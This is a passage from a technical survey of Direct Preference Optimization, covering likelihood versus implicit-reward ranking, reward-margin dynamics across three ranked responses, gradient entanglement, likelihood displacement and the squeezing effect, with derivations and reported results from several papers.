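Let $c$ be the reference model's error on a pair, defined as its log-probability for the loser minus its log-probability for the winner, so that $c$ is positive when the reference model gives the loser the higher probability. By their Theorem 4.1, the trained model ranks the pair correctly by likelihood if and only if the pair's DPO loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

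To prove this, let $d$ be the trained model's log-probability for the winner minus its log-probability for the loser. By definition, the reward margin is $m = \beta(d + c)$. The winner is at least as likely as the loser exactly when $d \ge 0$, which means $m \ge \beta c$. Since the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ falls as $m$ rises, this holds exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. The table shows what the theorem requires at $\beta = 0.1$, along with the gradient weight when the two likelihoods are equal.

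| Reference error $c$ (nats) | Margin needed | Loss needed | Gradient weight at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

DPO can correct an error of 5 nats. Correcting an error of 20 nats requires a loss below 0.127, and long before the loss gets that low, most of the gradient comes from other pairs. In the first row, the reference model ranks the pair correctly by 5 nats, and the loss can rise from 0.693 to 0.974 before the order reverses.

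DPO can keep the reference model's order because its gradient weight depends on the reward margin, not on which response is more likely. At the first step, a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by 20 nats gets the same weight as one that it ranks incorrectly by 20 nats. As both margins grow, both weights shrink at the same rate, although only the incorrectly ranked pair still needs its order reversed.

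How far the loss must fall to correct a ranking error depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, it has to fall only to 0.598 to correct an error of 20 nats. At $\beta = 0.7$, the value in most of the translation experiments, it has to fall to 0.030 to correct an error of just 5 nats. The translation models may well have kept many of their original likelihood orders while their margins rose, but the published margins are not enough to show whether they did.

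Many of the largest reference errors are hardly errors in the ordinary sense. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user thanks the assistant for advice about VPN services. The preferred response is a long paragraph of further tips, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model assigns the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher, mainly because the paragraph contains many more tokens. To reverse that order at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would need a reward margin of about 46. Chen and colleagues also found that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones.

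However, length doesn't fully explain DPO's failure on this pair. Its average loss over three training runs was 3.05, well above the starting value of 0.693, so in at least one run the implicit reward was also higher for the dispreferred response.

Kyunghyun Cho, who coauthored the study, explains the result more simply in *Continued musing on DPO* by replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero when a condition holds and grows linearly when it fails. With DPO's usual settings, that loss is proportional to $\max(0, -m)$. It is zero as soon as the trained model favours the winner at least as much as the reference model did. If the reference model favours the loser by 20 nats, a trained model that favours it by 19.9 nats has zero loss on that pair and learns nothing more from it.

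The hinge version makes DPO's objective clear but understates DPO's effect. Every margin begins at zero, so under the hinge loss training would never start. The logistic loss in ordinary DPO begins at 0.693, and minimizing it still increases the margin after it turns positive, though more and more weakly. Cho is therefore wrong to suggest that ordinary DPO also begins with a loss very close to zero and so learns very little.

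### Likelihood order and win rate

If likelihood order matters because it shapes what the model writes, improving the order should improve the writing. Chen and colleagues tested this during a Pythia 2.8B run. At several points they generated 500 responses to training prompts and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's responses. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Test loss was still falling at that stage, rather than rising as it usually does with overfitting.

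In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference log-ratio in the loss by a factor $\gamma$ and trained a model at each of nine values from 0 to 2. Ordinary DPO has $\gamma = 1$, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss. When $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher, accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. When it was lower, the model's weights moved further from their starting point, and accuracy and win rate no longer moved together.

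Chen and colleagues guess that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability that a model gets from its original training. The experiment involves one small model and one automated judge, so it doesn't show where the turning point lies for other models. It does show that raising likelihood ranking accuracy is a poor goal in itself because, as Chen and colleagues note, a model can get better at classifying given responses while it gets worse at writing new ones.

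### One model, two orders

The disagreement with the translation researchers is mostly about whether to read the ranking from implicit rewards or from likelihoods. In the worked example from the first section, training left the best response with a log-probability of −58 and the middle response with −52. The implicit rewards are in the right order, but the middle response is more likely than the best one.

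Theorem 4.1 accounts for this exactly. The reference model favoured the middle response by 10 nats, so the pair needs a margin of 1.0 to reverse that order and has only 0.4. Its loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513 and would have to reach 0.313. Any pair with a margin between 0 and $\beta c$ is ranked correctly by implicit reward but not by likelihood. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. If the reference model favours the better response by 10 nats and training reduces that lead to 3, the likelihoods are still in the right order although the margin is −0.7. Likelihood ranking accuracy then counts the pair as a success for DPO, even though the order came from the reference model and DPO weakened it.

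The best-against-middle pair may be fully learned even though the model still gives the middle response a higher likelihood. Suppose that annotators prefer the best response 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.4. The perfectly trained model then has a log-ratio of $-10 + 0.4/0.1 = -6$, the same as the model in the example, and more training on that pair would overshoot. RLHF would reach the same log-ratio, because its objective also weighs the reward against the distance from the reference model. A likelihood order that conflicts with the annotators can therefore mean either that DPO has failed or that it has correctly solved the problem that the developers set.

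Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat this case as a flaw in DPO. (They are a different group from the authors of the translation paper.) They argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF solution gives every preferred response the higher probability, which requires

$$c < \frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. When the condition fails, they say, DPO improves on the reference model without reaching agreement with human preferences. They describe an "undesirable solution space" of models that favour the loser less than the reference model did, but still favour it.

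That describes well what Chen and colleagues observed, but the claim about RLHF is weaker. The calculation behind the ideal accuracies shows that if the labels come from Bradley–Terry preferences, the DPO loss is lowest exactly at the RLHF solution, whether or not that solution puts the winner first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra of DPO's derivation holds in both cases. To prove that the two methods differ when the condition fails, they show that a slightly larger margin would lower the DPO loss further. But they assume that the recorded winner wins every time, and under that assumption a larger margin would also lower the loss when the condition is met. The difference therefore comes from the one-sided labels, which make the loss keep falling as the margin grows on every pair.

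They also found that the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the correction from the reward averaged only 0.20.

The first of those numbers is more useful. The spread is so wide that few of the wrongly ordered pairs are only slightly wrong, which helps explain why Chen and colleagues saw so few flips. The second number depends on the units of the reward. A correction of 0.20 at $\beta = 0.1$ means a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry is a preference of 50.5% against 49.5%. The rewards are more likely to come from a scoring model with a narrow scale than to reflect annotations that are nearly all random. If the true preferences were 75%, the correction would be 11 nats, and the condition would fail less often. Because the correction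 used was so small, the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs that the reference model has in the wrong order by any amount.

### Which order to care about

Likelihoods matter mainly because, as Chen and colleagues note, a model writes by sampling from them. In the worked example, the trained model would still produce the middle response far more often than the best one, and its good implicit rewards would not help a user.

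The DPO loss trains the implicit reward, so the implicit reward is the natural place to look for what DPO has learned. It also cancels much of what makes raw likelihoods hard to compare. Length, rare words and unusual layout make a response less likely under both the trained model and the reference model, and the ratio of the two likelihoods removes most of that shared penalty.

The likelihood of a single response can also be a poor guide to what a model will write. A helpful paragraph about VPN services can take an enormous number of forms. Each is far less likely than "You're welcome.", but together they may be more likely. In that case the model usually gives a helpful answer, even though nearly every pair of one such paragraph and the short reply counts as a ranking error. Users care about the total probability of good responses, which neither measure captures.

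The translation results support this. Beam search returns an output with high probability, and DPO clearly improved those outputs. The likelihoods must therefore have shifted towards better translations among the outputs that beam search explores, even if few of the training pairs changed order. Chen and colleagues' title, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, is too broad if it means that DPO learns nothing about order. It is accurate about the likelihoods of fixed pairs, where a rising reward margin does not prove that the model now gives the better response the higher probability.

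Their evidence is limited because all nine training runs use the same dataset, and its responses came from other models. When a model trains on its own samples, as in the translation experiments, the two responses in a pair are more alike, and the reference errors may be smaller. Chen and colleagues take their results as a reason to use stronger reference models and fresh samples.

### Changing the loss to fix the likelihoods

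If the goal is likelihood order, the theorem suggests no longer measuring progress from the reference model. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) start from this idea in *AMaPO*, writing the DPO loss as $-\log\sigma(s - t)$. The score $s = \beta d$ measures how far the trained model favours the winner, and $t = -\beta c$, the same quantity for the reference model, is the target that $s$ has to beat. In their view, DPO sets this target badly. When the reference model is confidently right, $t$ is high and DPO keeps training on a pair that is already in order, which they call overfitting. When the reference model is confidently wrong, $t$ is far below zero and DPO trains less on the pair while it is still out of order, which they call underfitting. These are the same pairs whose reward margin falls between 0 and $\beta c$, so whether this counts as underfitting depends on whether one wants the likelihoods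 or the rewards in order.

AMaPO has no reference model. It builds on SimPO, an earlier variant of DPO that compares length-normalised log-probabilities and sets the same fixed target for every pair. AMaPO instead sets each pair's target from the current batch. The target is zero for pairs that score at or above the batch average, and grows exponentially with the shortfall for pairs below it.

The table gives their results in percent for DPO, SimPO and AMaPO, in that order. UltraFeedback accuracy is for pairs like those in training. RM-Bench tests whether a model can tell apart responses that differ subtly in quality. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length.

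| Starting model | UltraFeedback accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 69.7 / 78.0 / 79.3 | 55.8 / 56.5 / 58.1 | 15.1 / 21.5 / 24.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 64.7 / 78.1 / 77.3 | 54.6 / 56.9 / 58.6 | 18.2 / 22.0 / 26.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2 / 81.4 / 82.9 | 53.2 / 54.9 / 55.5 | 26.8 / 32.1 / 34.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.2 / 84.5 / 84.0 | 53.4 / 55.7 / 56.5 | 40.3 / 44.7 / 46.1 |

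AMaPO is more accurate than DPO in every comparison. On UltraFeedback, however, SimPO already achieves most of the improvement for three of the four models, and AMaPO's adaptive target either raises accuracy by about a point or lowers it slightly. The adaptive target helps more on unfamiliar data. When both the prompts and the source of the responses were new, accuracy for the Mistral base model was 67.4% with DPO, 75.9% with SimPO and 83.0% with AMaPO.

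Removing one part of the method at a time gave mixed results. For the Llama-3 base model, every removal lowered the win rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three of the four removals raised it, in one case from 46.1% to 48.6%, although scores on a second benchmark fell.

On RM-Bench, too, the likelihoods are still far from a reliable ranking. In its hard pairs, the better response has the worse style. The Llama-3 base model ranks 15.0% of these pairs correctly after DPO and 25.4% after AMaPO, while guessing would get 50%.

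Comparing the accuracies requires some caution. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by raw likelihood but treat it as equivalent to the sign of each method's own score. With length normalisation, the two can differ whenever the responses differ in length, so part of DPO's deficit may be a length effect. DPO's scores on UltraFeedback, between 65% and 82%, are also much higher than any Chen and colleagues found for DPO models on AlpacaFarm, so the measure evidently depends heavily on where the pairs come from.

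Yang, Zhang and colleagues keep the reference model and raise the target instead. Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts an extra margin from the reward margin inside the loss:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

A pair with improbable responses gets a larger extra margin, so its gradient weight takes longer to fall. The formula can't be applied literally to whole responses. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.25$, a response with a log-probability of −60 would add about $3\times10^{25}$ to the margin, and the gradient weight would stay at 1 throughout training. The experiments presumably use probabilities on some other scale.

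In their main comparison, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO makes a small gain on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rates are 32.6% for CPO, 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. CPO's 90% confidence interval overlaps SimPO's and lies just above DPO's.

The difference is much larger with a bad reference model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues made three bad reference models by fine-tuning on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran both methods on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were between 15% and 17%, and CPO's were between 24% and 28%. The researchers also tracked the share of training pairs that had improved on the reference model but were still in the wrong order. This share rose at first under both methods, then dropped much faster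 under CPO. This fits the theorem, because measuring progress from the reference model does more harm when that model's order is worse.

A simpler fix is to replace every negative reference log-ratio with zero, so that DPO's target is never below zero. This removes the defect that the theory identifies, but it reached a win rate of only 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO with the same judge, so something else in CPO must account for much of its advantage. All of these results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and a stricter version of the method, which has the stronger guarantees, has not yet been tested experimentally.

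## How the three rewards move during training

The implicit rewards of the best, middle and worst responses all start at zero, and in the translation experiments the margins between them then grow. But all three rewards could rise or all three could fall, and the middle reward could stay midway between the other two, drift towards one of them, or overtake the best for a while. A short calculation shows how the DPO loss alone moves the rewards, and measurements on real models show how the network changes that movement.

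### Two margins that stay equal

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the two-response case. The equations below are a new, unpublished extension of that analysis to three responses.

Suppose the model has a separate logit (a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability) for each response. The best, middle and worst responses have logits $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Let $a$ be the reward margin of the best response over the middle one, and $b$ the margin of the middle response over the worst. Training uses both adjacent pairs equally often, with plain gradient descent in very small steps. A prime marks a rate of change.

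Each pair raises its winner's logit and lowers its loser's, at a rate of $\beta$ times the pair's gradient weight:

$$z_1' = \beta\,\sigma(-a), \qquad z_2' = \beta\big(\sigma(-b) - \sigma(-a)\big), \qquad z_3' = -\beta\,\sigma(-b).$$

The middle response wins one pair and loses the other, so it gets a push in each direction. The margins change at the rates $a' = \beta(z_1' - z_2')$ and $b' = \beta(z_2' - z_3')$, which gives

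$$a' = \beta^2\big(2\sigma(-a) - \sigma(-b)\big), \qquad b' = \beta^2\big(2\sigma(-b) - \sigma(-a)\big).$$

Both margins start at zero and grow at the same rate, initially $\beta^2/2$, so they stay equal and the middle logit never moves. Their common value $m$ satisfies $m + e^m = 1 + \beta^2 t$, where $t$ is training time. The margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly, reaching 1 when $\beta^2 t$ is 2.7, 2 when it is 8.4, and 4 when it is 58.

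If the adjacent margins became unequal, training would shrink the difference. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $(a-b)' = 3\beta^2(\sigma(-a) - \sigma(-b))$, which is negative whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. A lasting difference therefore requires some asymmetry in the data, the loss or the network. A difference in quality isn't enough by itself, because each label records only which response won.

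The Plackett–Luce loss, which trains on the whole ranking at once, initially widens the margin between the middle and worst responses ($b$) faster than the margin between the best and middle ones ($a$). With separate logits, $b$ starts growing at the rate $\beta^2$ and $a$ at half that rate. This happens because the worst response is passed over in both of the choices in the Plackett–Luce formula, whereas the middle response is passed over in the first and chosen in the second.

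### When one pair is three times as common

Now suppose that middle–worst pairs appear three times as often as best–middle pairs, or equivalently that their loss has three times the weight. The equations become

$$a' = \beta^2\big(2\sigma(-a) - 3\sigma(-b)\big), \qquad b' = \beta^2\big(6\sigma(-b) - \sigma(-a)\big).$$

At the start, $b$ grows at $2.5\beta^2$, but $a$ falls at $0.5\beta^2$. The model first ranks the middle response above the best, even though every label is correct, because the middle response gets three pushes up for each push down and the best response gets only one push up.

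The error corrects itself because the gradient weight of the common pair falls as $b$ grows, so the rarer pair's influence catches up. In a numerical solution of the equations, $a$ falls to a minimum of about −0.07 and returns to zero when $b$ has reached about 1.2. Later the two margins grow at the same rate, with $b$ ahead by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The extra training on one pair therefore leaves a permanent difference in the margins that is unrelated to quality.

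The order initially reverses whenever the second pair has more than twice the weight of the first. A run that stops early or uses a very low learning rate could end before the order recovers.

A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) leads to the same result. A gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the current model implies it should. The size of the change also depends on how often the response appears. In this example the best response always wins, and the middle one wins three comparisons out of four. But the middle response appears four times as often, so it rises faster at first.

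The theorem also explains why the margins $a$ and $b$ stay close in size when the pairs are equally common. The middle response then wins half its comparisons. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the model implies a win rate below one half for the middle response, so training raises that response's reward and narrows $a$.

### Responses that share a network

A real language model doesn't have a separate logit for each response. Its responses share billions of parameters, so training on one pair also changes the margin of the other. Write $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ for the gradients of the three log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. With equally common pairs,

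$$a' = \beta^2\big(\|g_1-g_2\|^2\,\sigma(-a) + \langle g_1-g_2,\; g_2-g_3\rangle\,\sigma(-b)\big),$$

$$b' = \beta^2\big(\|g_2-g_3\|^2\,\sigma(-b) + \langle g_1-g_2,\; g_2-g_3\rangle\,\sigma(-a)\big).$$

The first term in each equation comes from the pair itself and can't be negative. The second comes from the other pair and can have either sign. With separate logits, the squared norms are 2 and the inner product is −1, which recovers the earlier equations.

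At the start, both gradient weights are one half, and the equations simplify to

$$a' = \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\langle g_1-g_2,\; g_1-g_3\rangle, \qquad b' = \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\langle g_2-g_3,\; g_1-g_3\rangle.$$

How the margins change at the start of training depends on where the middle response's gradient projects onto the line from the worst response's gradient to the best response's. If the projection falls between the two ends, the best-over-middle and middle-over-worst margins both grow at first. If it falls beyond the best response's end, the best-over-middle margin shrinks at first. The sum of the two margins can't shrink at the start of training, because its rate of change is $\frac{\beta^2}{2}\|g_1-g_3\|^2$.

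The middle response also cancels out of the first update. The two pairs move the parameters along $(g_1-g_2) + (g_2-g_3) = g_1-g_3$, the same direction as a single best–worst pair. Likewise, the 31 consecutive pairs from a list of 32 translations initially add up to the update from the best–worst pair. The intermediate ranks therefore contribute almost nothing while the margins are small. This may partly explain why adding the middle translation made so little difference to the BLEURT scores, but it doesn't explain why consecutive pairs did so much worse.

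The schemes separate later. With separate logits, at the time when best–middle–worst training has brought both adjacent margins to 2, and so the best-over-worst margin to 4, best–worst training has brought it to only 2.7. The difference arises because a pair's gradient weight depends on its own margin, and two short steps keep more weight than one long one. A larger best-over-worst margin under the first scheme is therefore not a sign of better learning. (Practical optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradients, so all these rates are only a rough guide to real runs.)

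### The halfway control

One way to test whether DPO learns a ranking is to train only on best–worst pairs and check whether the middle response's reward falls between the other two. If it does, the model seems to have learned a comparison that was not in its training data.

With separate logits, this happens automatically. Training raises the best response's logit by some amount $\Delta$, lowers the worst response's by the same amount, and leaves every other logit alone. Turning the logits into probabilities then shifts all the log-probabilities equally. So for any response outside the training pair,

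$$\hat r_{\text{other}} = \frac{\hat r_{\text{best}} + \hat r_{\text{worst}}}{2}.$$

A model could give every response other than the best and worst a reward halfway between theirs, even if that response is better than the "best" one or is a page of random characters. If the best-over-worst margin is 2, each adjacent margin is then exactly 1. This model would place every middle response correctly and get a perfect score on the full order without having learned anything about middle responses.

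Intermediate rewards are therefore evidence of a learned ranking only if they depart from the midpoint in line with the quality of the responses. For example, one could take two responses that the model never trained on, one nearly as good as the best and one nearly as bad as the worst, and check whether the first gets the higher reward.

Kim and colleagues' theorem includes a version of this control, since it predicts no change for a response that appears in no training pair. This can't be exactly true, because probabilities must sum to 1, but the common shift accounts for the difference. Kim and colleagues also trained a real model for one gradient step on a single pair. The winner became more probable, the loser became less probable, and the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly moved. But a response similar in meaning to the winner gained noticeably, so real models do depart from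 the halfway control, at least through similarity.

### Tracking responses that DPO never trained on

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured these departures. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic's HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared up to 14 kinds of response and tracked their average log-probabilities during training. The responses included the preferred and rejected ones, several rephrasings of each, answers to other questions, and scrambled words.

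In the DPO runs, the log-probability of the preferred response rose slightly at first, then fell the most slowly. ChatGPT's rephrasings of that response fell faster, its rephrasings of the rejected response faster still, and the rejected response fastest. This order was consistent across models and datasets.

The average implicit rewards are therefore in the same order. With separate logits, the rewards for both sets of rephrasings would have been at the midpoint. Instead, they differ in the right direction, although no rephrasing appeared in the training data. This is better evidence that the model learned an order than the fact that the middle output's reward falls between the other two.

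It is less clear what property of the responses the order reflects. ChatGPT rephrased responses in two ways. In one, it was told to keep the meaning and change the words, and in the other, to keep the format and change the meaning as much as possible. Both kinds of rephrasing of the preferred response fell at a similar speed. If the second kind really had a different meaning, this suggests that a response earned reward by looking like the preferred one, whether or not it was a good answer. But the one full example that Ren and Sutherland print shows little change of meaning. The preferred response asks what happened with a cigarette smell, and the rephrasing meant to change the meaning asks for details about the odor.

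The curves are also averages over 500 prompts, so they don't show how often all four rewards were in the right order for a single prompt. In addition, a rephrasing is not necessarily of middling quality.

### Rewards that fall while margins grow

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, every response in the comparison lost probability, including the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues had seen the same thing in *From r to Q*, where they trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned the model on the task before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected summaries fell, while the margin between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

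The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on margins. Kim and colleagues note that if a model minimises the loss, so does any model that multiplies the probabilities of all the training responses to a prompt by the same factor and gives the remaining probability to other responses.

Rafailov and colleagues go further and argue that the rewards should fall. Averaged over responses that the reference model would write, the implicit reward is

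$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The average reward of responses sampled from the reference model is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the trained model differs from the reference. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Those responses then look like typical outputs of the reference model, so their average reward has to fall too.

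The identity holds for any change to the model, whatever the cause, and doesn't predict how far the rewards will fall. The step from reference outputs to preferred responses also requires the fine-tuned model to reproduce the whole distribution of preferred responses, which a short round of fine-tuning doesn't achieve. Ren and Sutherland found that the preferred responses kept gaining probability as long as ordinary fine-tuning continued, so their probability could still rise when DPO began.

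### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues explain the fall through the gradients of the two responses. They call the effect gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. After one small step on that pair,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

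where $C$ is positive and combines the step size, $\beta$ and the gradient weight. The first term in the upper line is the effect of raising the winner. The second is the side effect of lowering the loser. If the two gradients are similar, lowering the loser also lowers the winner.

Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the winner and 9 for the loser, and the inner product is 5. The winner's log-probability then changes by $-C$ and the loser's by $-4C$, so both fall and the gap between them grows by $3C$. If the two norms are swapped, the winner's log-probability rises by $4C$ and the loser's by $C$, and the gap again grows by $3C$. The winner's log-probability rises while the loser's falls only when the inner product is smaller than both squared norms.

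Yuan and colleagues trained two models on the same summarisation data and tracked the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries on held-out examples. Both kinds of summary became more likely overall with Mistral 7B and less likely with Llama-3 8B. In each case the two log-probabilities rose and fell together from step to step while the gap between them widened. A joint fall is more common than a joint rise, because the rejected response often has the larger gradient.

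A joint rise can also be a problem if the rejected response is dangerous, because a growing margin doesn't guarantee that the model has become less likely to write it.

With two responses, a small step on their own pair can't shrink the margin between them, because the margin's rate of change is proportional to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. This guarantee doesn't hold with three responses. Because of the inner product in the three-response equations, a step on a middle–worst pair can reduce the best-over-middle margin, as happened in the example with unequal frequencies.

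### Where the lost probability goes

If the preferred response becomes less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

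In the simplest experiment, each run uses one prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and each response is a single token. Each model was first fine-tuned on the preferred answers, then trained with DPO on a single pair of responses. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with another meaning |
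|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers have opposite meanings, the lost probability goes to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. But when they are similar, much of it can go to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

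Razin and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the model's token vectors. Training on a pair moves the model's internal state along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. The subtraction cancels the part that the two vectors share, and what remains may point in a quite different direction from the preferred token's vector.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose Yes is at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2 on a scale of negativity. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves its internal state by $1 - 2 = -1$, and each token's logit changes by its position times that movement. Yes gains 1, No loses 1 and Never loses 2. The margin of No over Never has grown as intended, but Yes now has the highest implicit reward. If an external ranking puts Yes last, training on a correct best-over-middle pair has given the worst response the highest reward. The halfway control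 would not produce this error, because it keeps every other response below the winner.

The results in the table are partly due to the high starting probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.99 can hardly become more likely, so nearly every large change has to be a fall. But Razin and colleagues found similar results in base models without the initial fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, although the account in *From r to Q* might suggest that it is.

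The effect also appears with full responses. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

To find the training pairs responsible, they use a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

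$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the preferred response to become less likely, $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle > \|g_w\|^2$, with internal vectors in place of gradients. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the preferred response's probability.

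### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland saw even unrelated sentences lose probability, which similarity between the two responses doesn't easily explain. They attribute the loss to what they call the squeezing effect, which comes from lowering the probability of an option that is already unlikely.

When training lowers the probability of one token, the softmax gradient raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains nearly all of the probability removed. The table shows the result of applying this update rule once, with an effective step size of 0.5, to a distribution over four options.

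| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 90% | 93.2% |
| Second | 9% | 6.2% |
| Third | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Rejected | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The top token's probability rose by more than three percentage points. The rejected token had a probability of only 0.1% before the update, so it could account for at most 0.1 points of that gain. The rest came from tokens that were not part of the update.

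This seems to contradict the halfway control, in which all responses outside the pair move together. The results differ because language models choose one token at a time. At the first token, both responses follow the same prompt, so raising one and lowering the other have canceling effects on the rest of the distribution. Once the responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens after different text, so nothing fully cancels the squeeze on the rejected side.

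Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability by recording the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while almost everything else fell. The tokens don't necessarily form a sensible response, because the model picks each one to continue the preferred text up to that point. But the rise shows that the model's predictions had become much more concentrated, which may help explain why models repeat themselves after too much DPO.

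The squeeze also helps explain why the preferred response can become more likely at first and less likely later. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO keeps making the rejected response less likely, which strengthens the squeeze as training continues. Longer fine-tuning before DPO makes the later fall steeper, because it sharpens the model's predictions and leaves the rejected response less likely when DPO starts.

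*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) found the same rise and fall in a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, where the lost probability went to responses outside the training pairs. The paper explains the fall by showing that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This explanation is less convincing, because training changes the probability through its logit, and a tiny probability barely changes when its logit does. Multiplying the two effects gives a gradient with respect to the logit whose size never exceeds $\beta$ and shrinks as the margin grows.

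*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same thing. It traces them to negative gradients that amplify errors in directions where the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser that penalises such curvature. It is probably better to keep the two terms separate, because displacement is the fall in the preferred response's probability and squeezing is one possible cause of it. In the single-token experiments, both responses follow the same prompt, so similarity between their vectors is the more likely cause of displacement.

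### Why the source of the pairs matters

If the damage comes from pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by first fine-tuning a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the preferred and the rejected responses. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on preferred responses, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The log-probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly.

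A simpler way to get likely responses is to sample them from the model. In Yan and colleagues' toy model, the fall was mildest when both responses in each pair started with a high probability, as the model's own samples would. The best response's probability then peaked around 0.6, and little probability shifted to responses outside the pairs.

Kim and colleagues emphasise a different benefit of sampling. DPO gets no direct information about responses that never appear in its pairs, so training on a dataset without good responses does little to make the model favour them. In a simplified theoretical model, they prove that the training signal is stronger when high-quality responses appear more often. This result supports training in repeated rounds, with the language model generating new responses for each round.

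Experiments also suggest that displacement can come from interactions between different pairs. After one gradient step on a whole dataset instead of a single pair, many preferred responses lost probability. Part of this drop may come from similarities in meaning, which let the update for one response affect another.

The translation experiments used the model's own samples, so squeezing was probably milder there than in Ren and Sutherland's runs. But competing translations of the same sentence share most of their words, which makes gradient entanglement more likely. This entanglement may be why the winning translation lost probability in Yang's thesis.

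## Why the gaps between neighbouring ranks are unequal, and whether their size means anything

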